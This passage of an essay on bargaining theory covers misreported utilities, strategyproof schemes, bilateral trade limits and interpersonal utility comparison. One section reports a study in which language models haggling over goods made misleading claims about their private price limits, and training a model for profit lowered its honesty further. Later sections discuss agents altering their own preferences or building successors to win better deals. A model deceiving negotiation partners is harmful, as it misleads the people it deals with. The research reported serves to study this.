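This result assumes that one agent is honest, that the liar knows that agent's utilities and all the options, and that the liar can report any utility function. Even then, it is nearly true by definition, and its strength depends on which outcomes the liar can reach by misreporting. Under the Nash rule, the liar can reach nearly every outcome worth having. If the rule instead tosses a coin and lets the winner decide, the liar can reach many lotteries, but it gets the one it likes best by being honest.

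### When both sides lie

If the Union copies the country's trick and claims that only a tariff of 0.1 is acceptable, no tariff looks acceptable to both sides and the talks fail. Armstrong notes that two liars who each try to force their favourite outcome normally end up at the disagreement point. He leaves open whether rounds of lying and counter-lying would settle into something better.

Economists had already studied a version of this question by treating the statements as moves in a game and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of statements where neither agent can gain by changing its own. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, considered the Nash rule when everyone knows how the agents rank the outcomes and that neither is risk-seeking. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises their result that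 each agent does best by claiming to be as little averse to risk as its ranking allows, whatever the other agent states. When the agents divide a single good, they end up with equal shares.

Ben therefore states an *a* of 1 whatever his true *a* is. Ann's utility is already a straight line, so she has nothing to exaggerate. If Ben's true *a* is 1/2, the Nash rule should give him a third of the good, but he gets half. None of the good is wasted, but the outcome no longer depends on how risk-averse Ben is, and he and Ann could have split the good equally without stating any utilities.

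With several goods, the agents can also lie about which goods they prefer. Suppose Ann and Ben each own half a crate of apples and half a crate of pears. Ann's true utility is *p*^(2/3) *q*^(1/3), where *p* is her amount of apples and *q* her amount of pears, and Ben's is the same with the two fruits swapped. Both claim to care only about the total amount of fruit.

Ben claims to value any crate's worth of fruit as much as the one he starts with, so a rule that never leaves anyone worse off than without a deal must give him at least one crate in total. That leaves Ann at most one crate, whatever she states. Her favorite mix within that limit is two thirds of a crate of apples and one third of a crate of pears. Ben faces the same limit and wants the opposite mix, so both can have their favorite. Neither can do better with a different lie, and the outcome is on the true frontier.

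According to their stated utilities, Ann and Ben have nothing to gain from trading, and every division that gives each of them one crate's worth is equally good. The rule therefore needs a tie-break, and they reach the good division by both proposing it.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved the general result behind this example. For a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, every competitive allocation from equal incomes is an equilibrium outcome of the lying game. Such an allocation is what the agents would buy with equal budgets at prices where demand matched supply, if nobody could buy more of a good than exists. With two agents, any equilibrium in which both report linear utilities gives one of these allocations. Kıbrıs extends the result to agents who start with different holdings and, under an extra condition on their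 true preferences, to larger groups.

So mutual lying can produce an efficient result that many people would call fair, though it need not be the result the chosen rule would give with the true utilities. The result can also be inefficient. In an example from Kıbrıs, two people, each with half a unit of money, decide how much to spend on a public good. In one equilibrium they spend 0.7, of which the first pays 0.2. Both would be better off if the first paid 0.3 and they spent 0.8. The rule in this example is contrived, because it switches abruptly from favouring one person to favouring the other, but it meets the usual requirements: judged by the stated utilities, its results are efficient and leave nobody worse off.

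### Schemes in which honesty always pays

Another approach is to start from strategyproof rules and ask what must be given up to use them. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, answered this for voting. Each voter ranks a finite list of alternatives without ties, and the scheme turns the ballots into a probability for each alternative. The scheme is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever their utilities are and however the others vote.

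Gibbard proved that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over "unilateral" schemes, in which only one voter has any influence on the result, and "duple" schemes, in which only two alternatives can ever win. Not every such lottery is strategyproof, so Gibbard's full theorem adds two conditions on the schemes in it. Moving an alternative up a ballot must never lower its chance of winning, and reordering a ballot without changing which alternatives fill the top few places must not change those alternatives' combined chance of winning.

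To see why the second condition is needed, suppose a voter could raise the combined chance of their top three alternatives by one percentage point by reordering their ballot. A voter who values those three almost equally and finds the others nearly worthless would gain by doing so. The scheme cannot treat that voter differently from others with the same ranking, because it uses only the rankings.

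Random dictatorship, which draws a ballot at random and chooses its top alternative, is strategyproof. Drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is also strategyproof. Gibbard uses this second scheme to correct an earlier suggestion that only variants of random dictatorship are strategyproof. But the draw may leave out an alternative that everyone prefers to both of those drawn. If there are at least three alternatives and a scheme must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, the only strategyproof schemes are those that pick a dictator by lottery, a result Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. If there must also be no other lottery that every voter prefers, the same voter has to be dictator every time.

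Ann and Ben state utilities and not just rankings, but this leaves little room for a better procedure. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) covers procedures in which the players' moves can be anything, including statements of utility, as long as the numbers of players, moves and alternatives are finite. It shows that if such a procedure guarantees every player, whatever their utilities, a move that is best against anything the others might do, then the procedure is again a lottery over unilateral and duple procedures when players use these moves.

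This result is weaker than the claim that only lotteries over dictators give agents no reason to lie. A procedure that lets Ann choose from a short menu of lotteries is unilateral even if her favourite outcome is not on the menu. The theorem also requires the procedure to work for every possible set of utilities. Payments that reward honesty (covered in a later section) avoid this requirement by assuming that everyone wants more money.

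Random dictatorship gives Ann no reason to lie, because she gets whatever she says she likes best if her name is drawn, and her answer has no effect otherwise. It is wasteful because a dictator has no reason to choose a compromise. In case 1 of the table, a fair coin toss between the agents gives an even chance of A or C, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. B would give each of them 0.95, and even D and E are better than the coin toss.

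Gibbard's proof that an efficient and honest scheme needs a permanent dictator uses the same idea. Suppose one voter is the dictator with probability *α*, and the other voters all share a different favourite. Everyone gets utility 1 from their own favourite and 0 from the other one. The first voter's expected utility is then *α* and everyone else's is 1 − *α*. Every voter would be better off with a compromise worth slightly more to them than that, but the scheme never picks it because it is nobody's favourite.

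Random dictatorship wastes more when the available compromises are better. When Ann and Ben both have linear utilities for a single good, each values a coin toss for all of it as much as half of it, so the toss wastes nothing. If Ben's *a* is 1/2 instead, half the good is worth 0.71 to him and the toss is worth only 0.5.

### A buyer and a seller

Gibbard's standard of honesty requires telling the truth to be an agent's best move whatever the others do. A weaker standard requires this only when the agent expects the others to be honest. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, applied the weaker standard to one of the simplest deals, in which a seller owns an object that a buyer may want and the two can agree on a price.

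A seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to them but have only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. Their values are independent, and both are risk-neutral. A good procedure would transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more, make honesty each trader's best policy when the other is honest, give each trader an expected gain of at least zero, and need no outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do all of this if each trader's value can fall anywhere within a range and the two ranges overlap.

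Their result covers haggling and bluffing as well as procedures that ask for honest statements. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask the traders for their values in private, work out what each would have done in the game, and impose the outcome. A trader who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by playing the original game differently, which is impossible in an equilibrium. The traders can therefore achieve anything they could by bluffing through a procedure that rewards honesty, so the proof only needs to rule out procedures of that kind.

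Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, under any workable procedure, the average gap between the values in the deals that go through must be at least 1/2. But the average gap across all cases where the buyer values the object more is only 1/3. Some worthwhile deals therefore have to fail, and losing those with the smallest gaps sacrifices the least value. Under the best attainable procedure, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

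The best procedure achieves 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, even though it loses 7 in every 16 of the worthwhile trades. The density of a gap *g* between the buyer's value and the seller's is 1 − *g*, so if every worthwhile trade took place, the expected total gain would be the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The best procedure only allows trades with a gap of at least 1/4, so its integral starts at 1/4 and equals 9/64. An oracle that revealed both values would let the traders collect the remaining 5/32 of the possible gains.

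A simple game achieves this. The traders name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *v* asks for (2/3)*v* + 1/4 and a buyer with value *w* offers (2/3)*w* + 1/12. If the seller values the object at 0.30 and the buyer values it at 0.50, the seller asks for 0.45 and the buyer offers about 0.42, so they don't trade, even though any price between 0.30 and 0.50 would have benefited both.

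The figure of 27/32 is specific to this example. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, studied a family of such games and found that for most beliefs the traders might hold, the equilibria they examined fall short of the largest achievable expected gain from trade. An outside party could make every worthwhile trade possible by subsidising the traders, but in the uniform case the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

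The impossibility result depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the impossibility also depends on how the traders value money. Two privately informed traders can sometimes trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on how much they value the object.

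### What a liar has to know

In the tariff example, the country's lie worked because the country knew that the Union would accept a tariff of 0.9. Suppose instead that, as far as the country knows, the Union might prefer no deal to any tariff above 0.8. The country still gets 0.5 in either case if it is honest. Claiming that only 0.9 is acceptable gets it 0.9 if the Union accepts and nothing otherwise. The lie is worth the risk only if the country thinks the chance that the Union will accept is above 5/9, or about 56%.

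This is why hiding one's own utilities offers some protection. Similarly, dealing with many partners can help because a false utility function designed to exploit one partner may ruin a deal with another. But hiding doesn't remove the incentive to lie. The buyer and seller who name prices know only a range for each other's values, yet both still shade their prices and lose trades. Having many buyers and sellers helps more in this case. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews research finding that trade becomes almost fully efficient as their numbers grow.

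A liar must also know which deals are possible. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, give an example with two postmen who can deliver each other's letters. Each would have to walk 8 metres to deliver his own. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who walks 8 metres to deliver everything, which saves each of them 4 metres on average. But the first postman can hide one of his letters, addressed to a house near the post office, so that his own round seems to be only 6 metres. He then appears to lose by walking 8 metres for both of them, so the other postman has to do it. The liar walks only 2 metres to deliver the hidden letter himself, which saves him 6.

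The lie fails if the postmen can also agree on uneven lotteries. They then settle on a 3/8 chance that the liar does the full round. When he doesn't, he still walks 2 metres, so his average walk is 4.25 metres. He saves only 3.75 metres, less than he would have saved by being honest.

Agents who expect to meet again can punish lies they discover, by becoming more sceptical or by telling others. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that if the penalty is severe enough, even a tiny chance of discovery makes lying irrational. But nobody finds the hidden letter in their example, so the penalty never applies. Lies about utilities may be even harder to discover, because Ben's true *a* is not an object that another agent could find.

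The remaining remedy is to examine the other agent's past choices, its reactions or, if it is a program, its code to find out what it really values. An agent could refuse to deal with anyone it cannot examine, or use only strategyproof procedures with them. An agent that expects to be examined might alter its own utilities beforehand, as the next section discusses. Even a good examination leaves some error, and Armstrong asks whether an agent that can lie only slightly can gain only slightly. The previous section's figures suggest so for the Nash rule: if Ben can overstate *a* by no more than 0.1, he gains at most about 0.05 of the good when his true *a* is 1/2 or more.

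### Language models that bargain

The theory assumes that agents know how to exploit their private information. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether language models do. Two copies of a model played a buyer and a seller haggling over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller had a private minimum. For rice, the seller's minimum was a random amount between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a price and a message at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of their two prices once the buyer's price reached the seller's, and got nothing if it never did.

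The researchers varied whether both sides, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other's limit. They ran five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba through 80 negotiations in each condition. Another model read the transcripts and rated how honest the informed side was about its own limit, and how much the uninformed side trusted claims it could not check. Both ratings ran from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. On the honesty scale, 0 meant an outright lie and 1 a misleading statement that was technically true.

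When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting, with averages between 2.25 and 2.69. Uninformed buyers still got 58–70% of the gain from the trade and uninformed sellers 62–68%, although theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. When both sides knew both limits, the split was close to even. The researchers suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it.

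At least 97.5% of the negotiations in every condition ended in a deal. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because the ranges of the buyers' and sellers' limits never overlapped. A deal was therefore always worthwhile, and a fixed price of $2.10 for the rice would have suited every buyer and seller.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the gain. Training it as an informed buyer lowered the average price by 45% of the total gain available and its honesty rating by 0.35 points. Training it as an informed seller raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the gain, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. Under one method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. When they trained one model to play both roles against itself, it made fewer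 deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

Nobody rewarded the model for deception, so the drop in honesty came from training it for profit. It is less clear that deception caused the profit. After the model trained against itself, its messages were as bland as before, but the prices it named went past the other side's limit. The experiment was also limited. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a reputation for lying could not hurt them, and the training used a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. All the honesty ratings came from GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five models in the bargaining.

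## What an oracle would leave undecided

Suppose Ann and Ben learn from the oracle that Ben's *a* is 1/2, so lies and careless answers no longer matter. If they have already agreed on the Nash rule and on what happens without a deal, this settles the division, and Ann gets two thirds of the good. To maximise the sum of their utilities instead, they would also need a unit for each utility function, which the oracle's report doesn't provide.

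In an example from Narens and Skyrms, Adam and Eve are deciding who does the washing. Even though they know each other's preferences perfectly, they can't tell whether Adam's loss from washing is smaller than Eve's gain from not washing, because there is no fact about how their units of utility compare.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Its three premises, in brief, are that each person has a utility function, that the moral ranking of prospects has one too, and that the moral ranking follows people's own evaluations wherever these don't conflict.

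Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example with fruit to prove the theorem. Ann and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana is worth 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. An apple is worth *p* to Ann, and a strawberry is worth *s* to Ben. On the moral scale, 1 means that both get bananas and 0 that both get coconuts. We want to know the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry.

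In one coin toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Ben the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann the apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben the strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of the apple or a coconut, and Ben an even chance of the strawberry or a coconut, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good. The value of apple-and-strawberry must therefore equal the value of apple-and-coconut plus the value of coconut-and-strawberry.

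Each of those two values depends on only one person. If Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's view counts, and she considers an apple as good as a chance *p* of a banana. So apple-and-coconut is worth *p* times *w*, where *w* is the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Ben a coconut. By the same reasoning, coconut-and-strawberry is worth *s* times *v*, where *v* is the moral value of giving Ben the banana and Ann the coconut. The answer is

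*wp* + *vs*,

a weighted sum of the two utilities, with *w* and *v* as the welfare weights. If both get bananas, *p* and *s* are replaced by 1 and the total has to be 1, so *w* + *v* = 1. The premises say nothing more about *w* except that it lies strictly between 0 and 1. But *w* is the moral value of satisfying Ann completely and Ben not at all, which is exactly what the two of them disagree about.

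Someone who cares about equality may not even accept the coin-toss step. If an apple is worth about as much to Ann as a strawberry is to Ben, the first toss always leaves them about equally well off, while the second always leaves one of them with a coconut and the other with something better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept the third premise for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

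For those who do accept it, *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) explains where the weights come from. Given a moral ranking and a utility function for each person, exactly one set of weights fits if everyone has some pair of prospects that only they care about. Ann and Ben have such pairs because they could also fail to reach a deal. But doubling Ben's utility function halves his weight. The weights also describe a moral ranking that somebody already holds, so they can't help anyone who is still looking for one.

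Harsanyi compared this to probability. People who choose consistently under uncertainty act as if they had assigned a probability to every event, even when they have too little evidence to justify the numbers. Similarly, anyone who ranks outcomes in line with the premises acts as if they had compared people's gains. Even if Ann and Ben refuse to discuss a comparison, any consistent way of choosing between them implies one.

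### Putting two agents on one scale

The most common way to fix the weights is to set each agent's utility at 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best, then add up the utilities. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Kenneth Arrow credited the scale in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, who had apparently told him about it in conversation.

Karni and Weymark derive relative utilitarianism by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's premises. They measure how strongly an agent prefers one prospect to another by finding what increase in its chance of getting its best outcome it would value equally. Under this condition, if Ann prefers the first of two prospects, Ben prefers the second as strongly, and nobody else cares, the two prospects must be equally good. If the strength is 0.2 for both, moving from the second prospect to the first adds 0.2 times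 Ann's weight and subtracts 0.2 times Ben's. The net change must be zero, so the weights are equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure of strength rests on a moral judgement. It treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends a different scale, on which everyone's utilities have the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The paper is mainly about weighing rival moral theories, but the same mathematics applies to people. It aims to give everyone an "equal say", and it rejects the 0–1 scale for looking only at the extremes. In one of its examples, a moral view forbids all lying and divides actions into the permitted and the forbidden. On the 0–1 scale, a single lie is as bad on this view as ten billion lives of agony are on a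 utilitarian view that limits how bad things can get.

The choice between these scales can decide who gets their way. Say Ann and Ben are choosing between four places for a holiday together. Ann only wants to be by the sea. Ben loves the mountains, can't stand the harbour, and has milder feelings about the rest.

| Place | Ann | Ben | Total on the 0–1 scale | Total with equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
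| Harbour | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Beach | 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| City | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| Mountains | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.54 |

On the 0–1 scale they go to the beach, which suits Ann. If we instead equalise the variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.5 for Ann and 0.39 for Ben. This multiplies her utilities by 2 and his by 2.54, so they go to the mountains. An oracle would confirm that Ann's and Ben's preferences are correct in both cases.

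There are other candidates. Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that the 0–1 scale has no special claim to fairness, since we could equally set the worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. On that scale, the mountains also win for Ann and Ben, by 0.63 to 0.56.

The result can also depend on places they would never visit. We can add a fifth place that Ben puts at 0.5 and Ann puts as far below the city as the city is below the beach. This place becomes the 0 on Ann's scale, so the city and the mountains rise from 0 to 0.5 for her. The mountains now beat the beach by 1.5 to 1.1 on the 0–1 scale.

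Redoing the scaling for every decision can also make the group's preferences circular. If there are only two options, the gap between them takes up each person's entire scale, so adding the utilities is the same as counting votes. With three people, one majority can then prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. *Statistical normalization methods* therefore recommends scaling over all the options that might ever come up, weighted by how likely they are. But this requires a probability for every decision the agents might face, and their utility functions do not contain those probabilities.

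Harsanyi also arrived at a sum by imagining a choice from behind a veil of ignorance, an approach Narens and Skyrms call his "gambit". An observer imagines having an equal chance of being Ann or Ben, complete with their tastes, and chooses the holiday that looks best from that position. When imagining life as Ann, the observer must rank prospects as Ann does, and likewise for Ben. Under these conditions, the observer again maximises a weighted sum.

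But the conditions do not settle how being Ann at the beach compares with being Ben in the mountains. Suppose that, to the observer, the difference in value between Ben's worst and best holidays is *r* times the difference between Ann's. The beach then scores 1 + 0.1*r* and the mountains score *r*, so the observer chooses the beach if *r* is below about 1.11 and the mountains if it is above. Ann might put *r* at 0.8 and Ben at 1.5, although each fully respects the other's tastes. An oracle could report both numbers, since they describe what Ann and Ben would choose as observers, but it could not tell them whose number to use.

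### Whether one person's gain is really larger

Economists have long disagreed about whether there is any fact about how one person's utility compares with another's. Sceptics usually appeal to Lionel Robbins, who explained his views in a short 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted as Robbins 1997). As Karni and Weymark quote him, the assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration." We can observe what Ann and Ben choose, but on this view no observation could show that her gain is larger than his.

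Many readers have taken Robbins to mean that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. An article on Mises Wire, which publishes economists of the Austrian school, argues that he never ruled them out in that way. Robbins thought his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod had very slender practical implications. He could make comparisons like everyone else, as long as he did not present them as findings of economics.

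If a utility function only summarises choices, sceptics about comparing utility between people are right, because doubling the function changes no choice. Harsanyi replied that we have evidence besides choices. We judge how others feel from their faces and words, and from how we would react in their place. If two people have similar bodies and backgrounds and behave alike in every way we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one of them feels everything ten times as strongly. On this view, our comparisons are often wrong because we know too little about how people differ.

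Ng also defends comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. The unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If Ann's gain consists of twelve such steps and Ben's of eight, hers is larger. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this assumes a step is worth the same to everybody, so a person who notices finer differences gains more from the same rise in income.

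Harsanyi's argument is convincing for two people who are much alike, but less so the more they differ. It is hard to apply to the tariff talks because a country and a union of countries have no facial expressions to interpret, and comparing their citizens' feelings would answer a different question from the one their negotiators are discussing.

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's feelings would leave a choice about how to use it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss an objection by Sen based on the difference between utility and well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total well-being is the same as if one had 10 and the other none, but their total utility is 4.5 with the equal division and 3.2 with the unequal one. Harsanyi's theorem applies to utilities, so the equal division ranks higher, while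 a classical utilitarian, who adds up well-being, would be indifferent. One might also decide to ignore part of what the oracle reports. *Statistical normalization methods* raises the case of a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that they would settle every collective decision. Putting everyone on the same scale would then mean deliberately departing from the facts for the sake of fairness.

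### Two rules, one set of utilities

Ann and Ben could use the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead, since neither is affected by the units, but both rules still involve welfare weights. The essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes them as "collective" normalisations, in which the scale of each agent's utility may depend on the utilities of the others. Under the Nash rule, an agent's weight is one divided by its gain. This is because the rule maximises the product of the gains, and a small change in the outcome alters that product by a proportion equal to the sum of the proportional changes in the two gains. At the maximum, no small change can make that sum positive. In Nash's barter, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the rule counts a unit of Jack's utility 2.4 times as much as a unit of Bill's, without any evidence that Jack's units are bigger.

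The two rules can also select different agreements even when both sides know all the utilities exactly. They differ because Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's condition on removing agreements (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*) with their condition on adding agreements (*monotonicity*).

In the tariff talks with utilities *t* and 1 − *t*, both rules give a tariff of 1/2. If a treaty then forbids tariffs above 1/2, the Nash tariff stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff drops to 1/3. The country loses a sixth of the range under the second rule, even though the treaty bans only tariffs that neither rule would have given it. This happens because the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain. The treaty cuts the country's best possible gain from 1 to 1/2 and leaves the Union's at 1, so equal fractions require 2*t* = 1 − *t*.

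That seems to favour Nash's rule, but his rule has an awkward case too. Suppose Ann and Ben can agree on an outcome worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, on the reverse, on a compromise worth 0.75 to each, or on any lottery between these. Disagreement is worth 0 to both. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both choose the compromise. If a new agreement worth 1 to Ann and 0.7 to Ben then becomes available, the Nash rule switches to it, because the product of the gains rises from 0.56 to 0.70. Ben is worse off, although his opportunities have only improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses a lottery between the new agreement and Ben's favourite, which gives each of them 0.77.

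Which case seems worse depends on whether you think what a person could have hoped for gives them a claim on the result. If it does, the country has lost part of its claim under the treaty, and a lower tariff is fair. If it doesn't, only the agreements that are still possible should count. Better information about the utilities doesn't help answer this question, and agents who disagree about it must still find a way to deal with each other, which a later section discusses.

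### What would have happened without a deal

All the rules except the sum also need a disagreement point. The oracle can report how much Ann would value each possible result of failed talks, but not which result would have occurred. That depends on what Ben and other people would have done, on the law and on luck.

The division also depends on what counts as having no deal. Suppose the good is worth *x* to Ann and 1 − *x* to Ben, and both get nothing if they part ways. The Nash rule then divides the good equally. Now suppose Ben can destroy something worth 0.2 to Ann and threatens to do so if the talks fail. If we take the threat as the starting point, Ann's gain is *x* + 0.2 and Ben's is still 1 − *x*, so the rule gives Ann only 0.4. We could learn from Ben's utility function whether he would rather not carry out the threat, but not whether he has committed himself to it or whether a fair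 division should take threats into account.

Tom Shlomi raised a harder version of the problem in the comments on *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong about how to split the gains from a trade. Agents often accept a poor deal in one situation in exchange for a better one in another. If both situations occur, anyone can check that the two deals balance, but some situations occur only with a certain probability. Imagine that Ann and Ben are farmers who agree in spring that whoever has the better harvest will give the other a third of it. Ben's harvest fails and Ann is asked to pay. The transfer is fair only if Ben would have paid had her harvest failed instead, and Shlomi notes that such things are often quite difficult to verify. The oracle could tell Ann that Ben hates giving away grain, but not whether he would have done it anyway.

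### Agents that change what they want

Ben cannot gain by lying to the oracle about his utility function, but he could still gain by changing the function itself. With *a* at 1/2, the Nash rule gives him a third of the good, which he values at 0.58. If he could change himself so that *a* was 1, the oracle would report the new value and he would get half, which is worth 0.71 by his original utility function.

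Unlike a lie, the change can hurt Ben later, because he keeps his new preferences. If someone later offers him 40% of another good for certain or a coin toss for all of it, he will now choose the toss, although he would previously have valued it at 0.50 and the sure share at 0.63. Whether the change is worthwhile therefore depends on how much is at stake in this negotiation compared with his later choices. A successor built for a single negotiation avoids most of this harm because it has no later choices to make.

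More drastic changes in preferences bring larger gains but are also more dangerous. In the tariff talks with three possible tariffs, the country could get 0.9 by pretending that it would rather have no deal than anything lower. If it truly came to prefer this, it would get 0.9 with the oracle's support. But if the Union did the same in the opposite direction, there would be no deal that both preferred to failure, and neither could save the talks by admitting to a bluff.

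In the same thread, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Shlomi that he did not worry much about giving agents incentives to be honest, because the cases that concerned him most were ones where everyone could read everyone else's mind, with some delay. He asked whether the problem was basically solved in those cases. Shlomi replied that agents could still modify themselves or create successors, so they would need reasons to pass on their utility functions unchanged. He thought that a solution to this would probably solve ordinary dishonesty as well. If agents could also see each other's histories, he expected existing bargaining theory to be good enough, provided that they tried to bargain well.

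Kokotajlo answered that he had meant histories too, including those of any predecessors. He imagined, for example, a French and a Russian AI that could each deduce in detail how the other had come to exist and read logs of the other's thinking through every round of modification. The exchange ends there, with both participants apparently close to agreement.

Histories help because they allow the remedy Shlomi suggested earlier in the thread, which is to treat a successor as if it had its creator's utility function, and a modified agent as if it still had its original one. Ann would then calculate Ben's share with *a* at 1/2, however he had changed himself. The change would gain him nothing in the negotiation and would still leave him worse off afterwards.

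This works as a deterrent only if Ben expects it. Suppose the country has made itself unable to accept a tariff below 0.9. If the Union insists on 0.5, the tariff the original utilities imply, the country will refuse and both will lose. The Union must be willing to bear that loss, and the country must have known this before it changed.

It is also unclear which of an agent's past utility functions is the right one. People change for reasons unrelated to bargaining. If Ben became less afraid of risk because he grew richer, he would lose a sixth of the good for no reason if he were held to his old *a*. A full history might show why he changed, but if getting a better deal was one of several motives, someone would still have to decide how much of the change to count. An agent built with negotiations in mind has no earlier version that bargaining didn't influence. One would have to ask what its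 makers wanted, and they may have wanted different things.

### What a sufficient oracle would have to reveal

Besides their utility functions, an oracle that settled the matter for Ann and Ben would have to reveal:

- **How their units compare**, if they use a rule that adds or equates their gains. If Robbins was right, there is nothing to reveal, and they have to choose a ratio themselves.
- **What would have happened otherwise**, both if they had made no deal and in situations that never arose but that their deal was meant to cover.
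- **How they came to want what they want**, including the aims of anyone who made or altered them, and which changes were meant to get a better deal.
- **Which rule is fair.** An oracle could report which rule each of them favours, but with *a* at 1/2 Ann gets 0.67 of the good under the Nash rule and 0.62 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, so they may well favour different ones.

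## Procedures that do not need the true utility functions

Two people can share a cake without stating their utility functions if one cuts it into two pieces and the other chooses a piece. According to premise 4 of the oracle argument, agents cannot remove the errors in each other's utilities by themselves. This may be true but not matter if a procedure like cutting and choosing gives a fair result anyway.

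### Divide and choose

Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, and Ann and Ben each spread 100 points over it. Ann gives 50 to each flavour, while Ben gives 80 to the chocolate and 20 to the vanilla. Any fraction of a flavour is worth that fraction of its points, so half of the chocolate is worth 25 points to Ann and 40 to Ben.

Ann cuts the cake and Ben chooses a piece. If she knows nothing about his tastes, she can cut between the flavours, which leaves her with 50 points whichever piece he takes. He takes the chocolate and gets 80. Ben can get at least 50 however she cuts, because two pieces worth 100 points to him together can't both be worth less than 50. Each of them can therefore be sure of at least half the cake by their own valuation, without having to believe anything the other says.

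If Ann knows Ben's tastes, she can get 68.5 points instead of 50 by putting 63% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The first piece is worth 50.4 points to Ben and the second 49.6, so he takes the first. But Ann is no longer guaranteed 50 points. If Ben really values the chocolate at 60 and the vanilla at 40, he takes the second piece and leaves her with 31.5.

The procedure can also waste some of the cake's value. If Ann doesn't know how Ben values the flavours, she has no reason to prefer cutting between them to cutting each in half, since every piece is worth 50 to her either way. If she halves both flavours, Ben gets 50 points when he could have had 80 without Ann getting any less. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that efficiency alone is a weak requirement, because giving everything to one agent is often efficient. Divide-and-choose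 guarantees both agents a fair share, but the result may not be Pareto efficient.

The fair share also differs from what the four bargaining rules recommend. If nobody gets any cake without a deal, the Nash rule gives Ben all the chocolate and Ann all the vanilla, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 61.5 points. Divide-and-choose can produce a different division from either rule. With a single uniform good, it gives Ann and Ben half each even when Ben's *a* is 1/2 and the Nash rule would give him a third. Someone who believes in the Nash rule would object that this ignores Ben's attitude to risk, but that would be an advantage to someone who thinks risk attitudes shouldn't affect a fair share.

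Each agent must also be able to take either piece. The tariff negotiators can't use the procedure in this form, because a tariff can't be divided into two pieces that the country and the Union could swap.

### Posted prices

An outsider can name a price for an object, and the seller and buyer trade if both accept it. Each does best by answering honestly, whatever the other does, because an answer affects only whether they trade, not the price. For example, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 gains nothing by refusing a price of 0.5.

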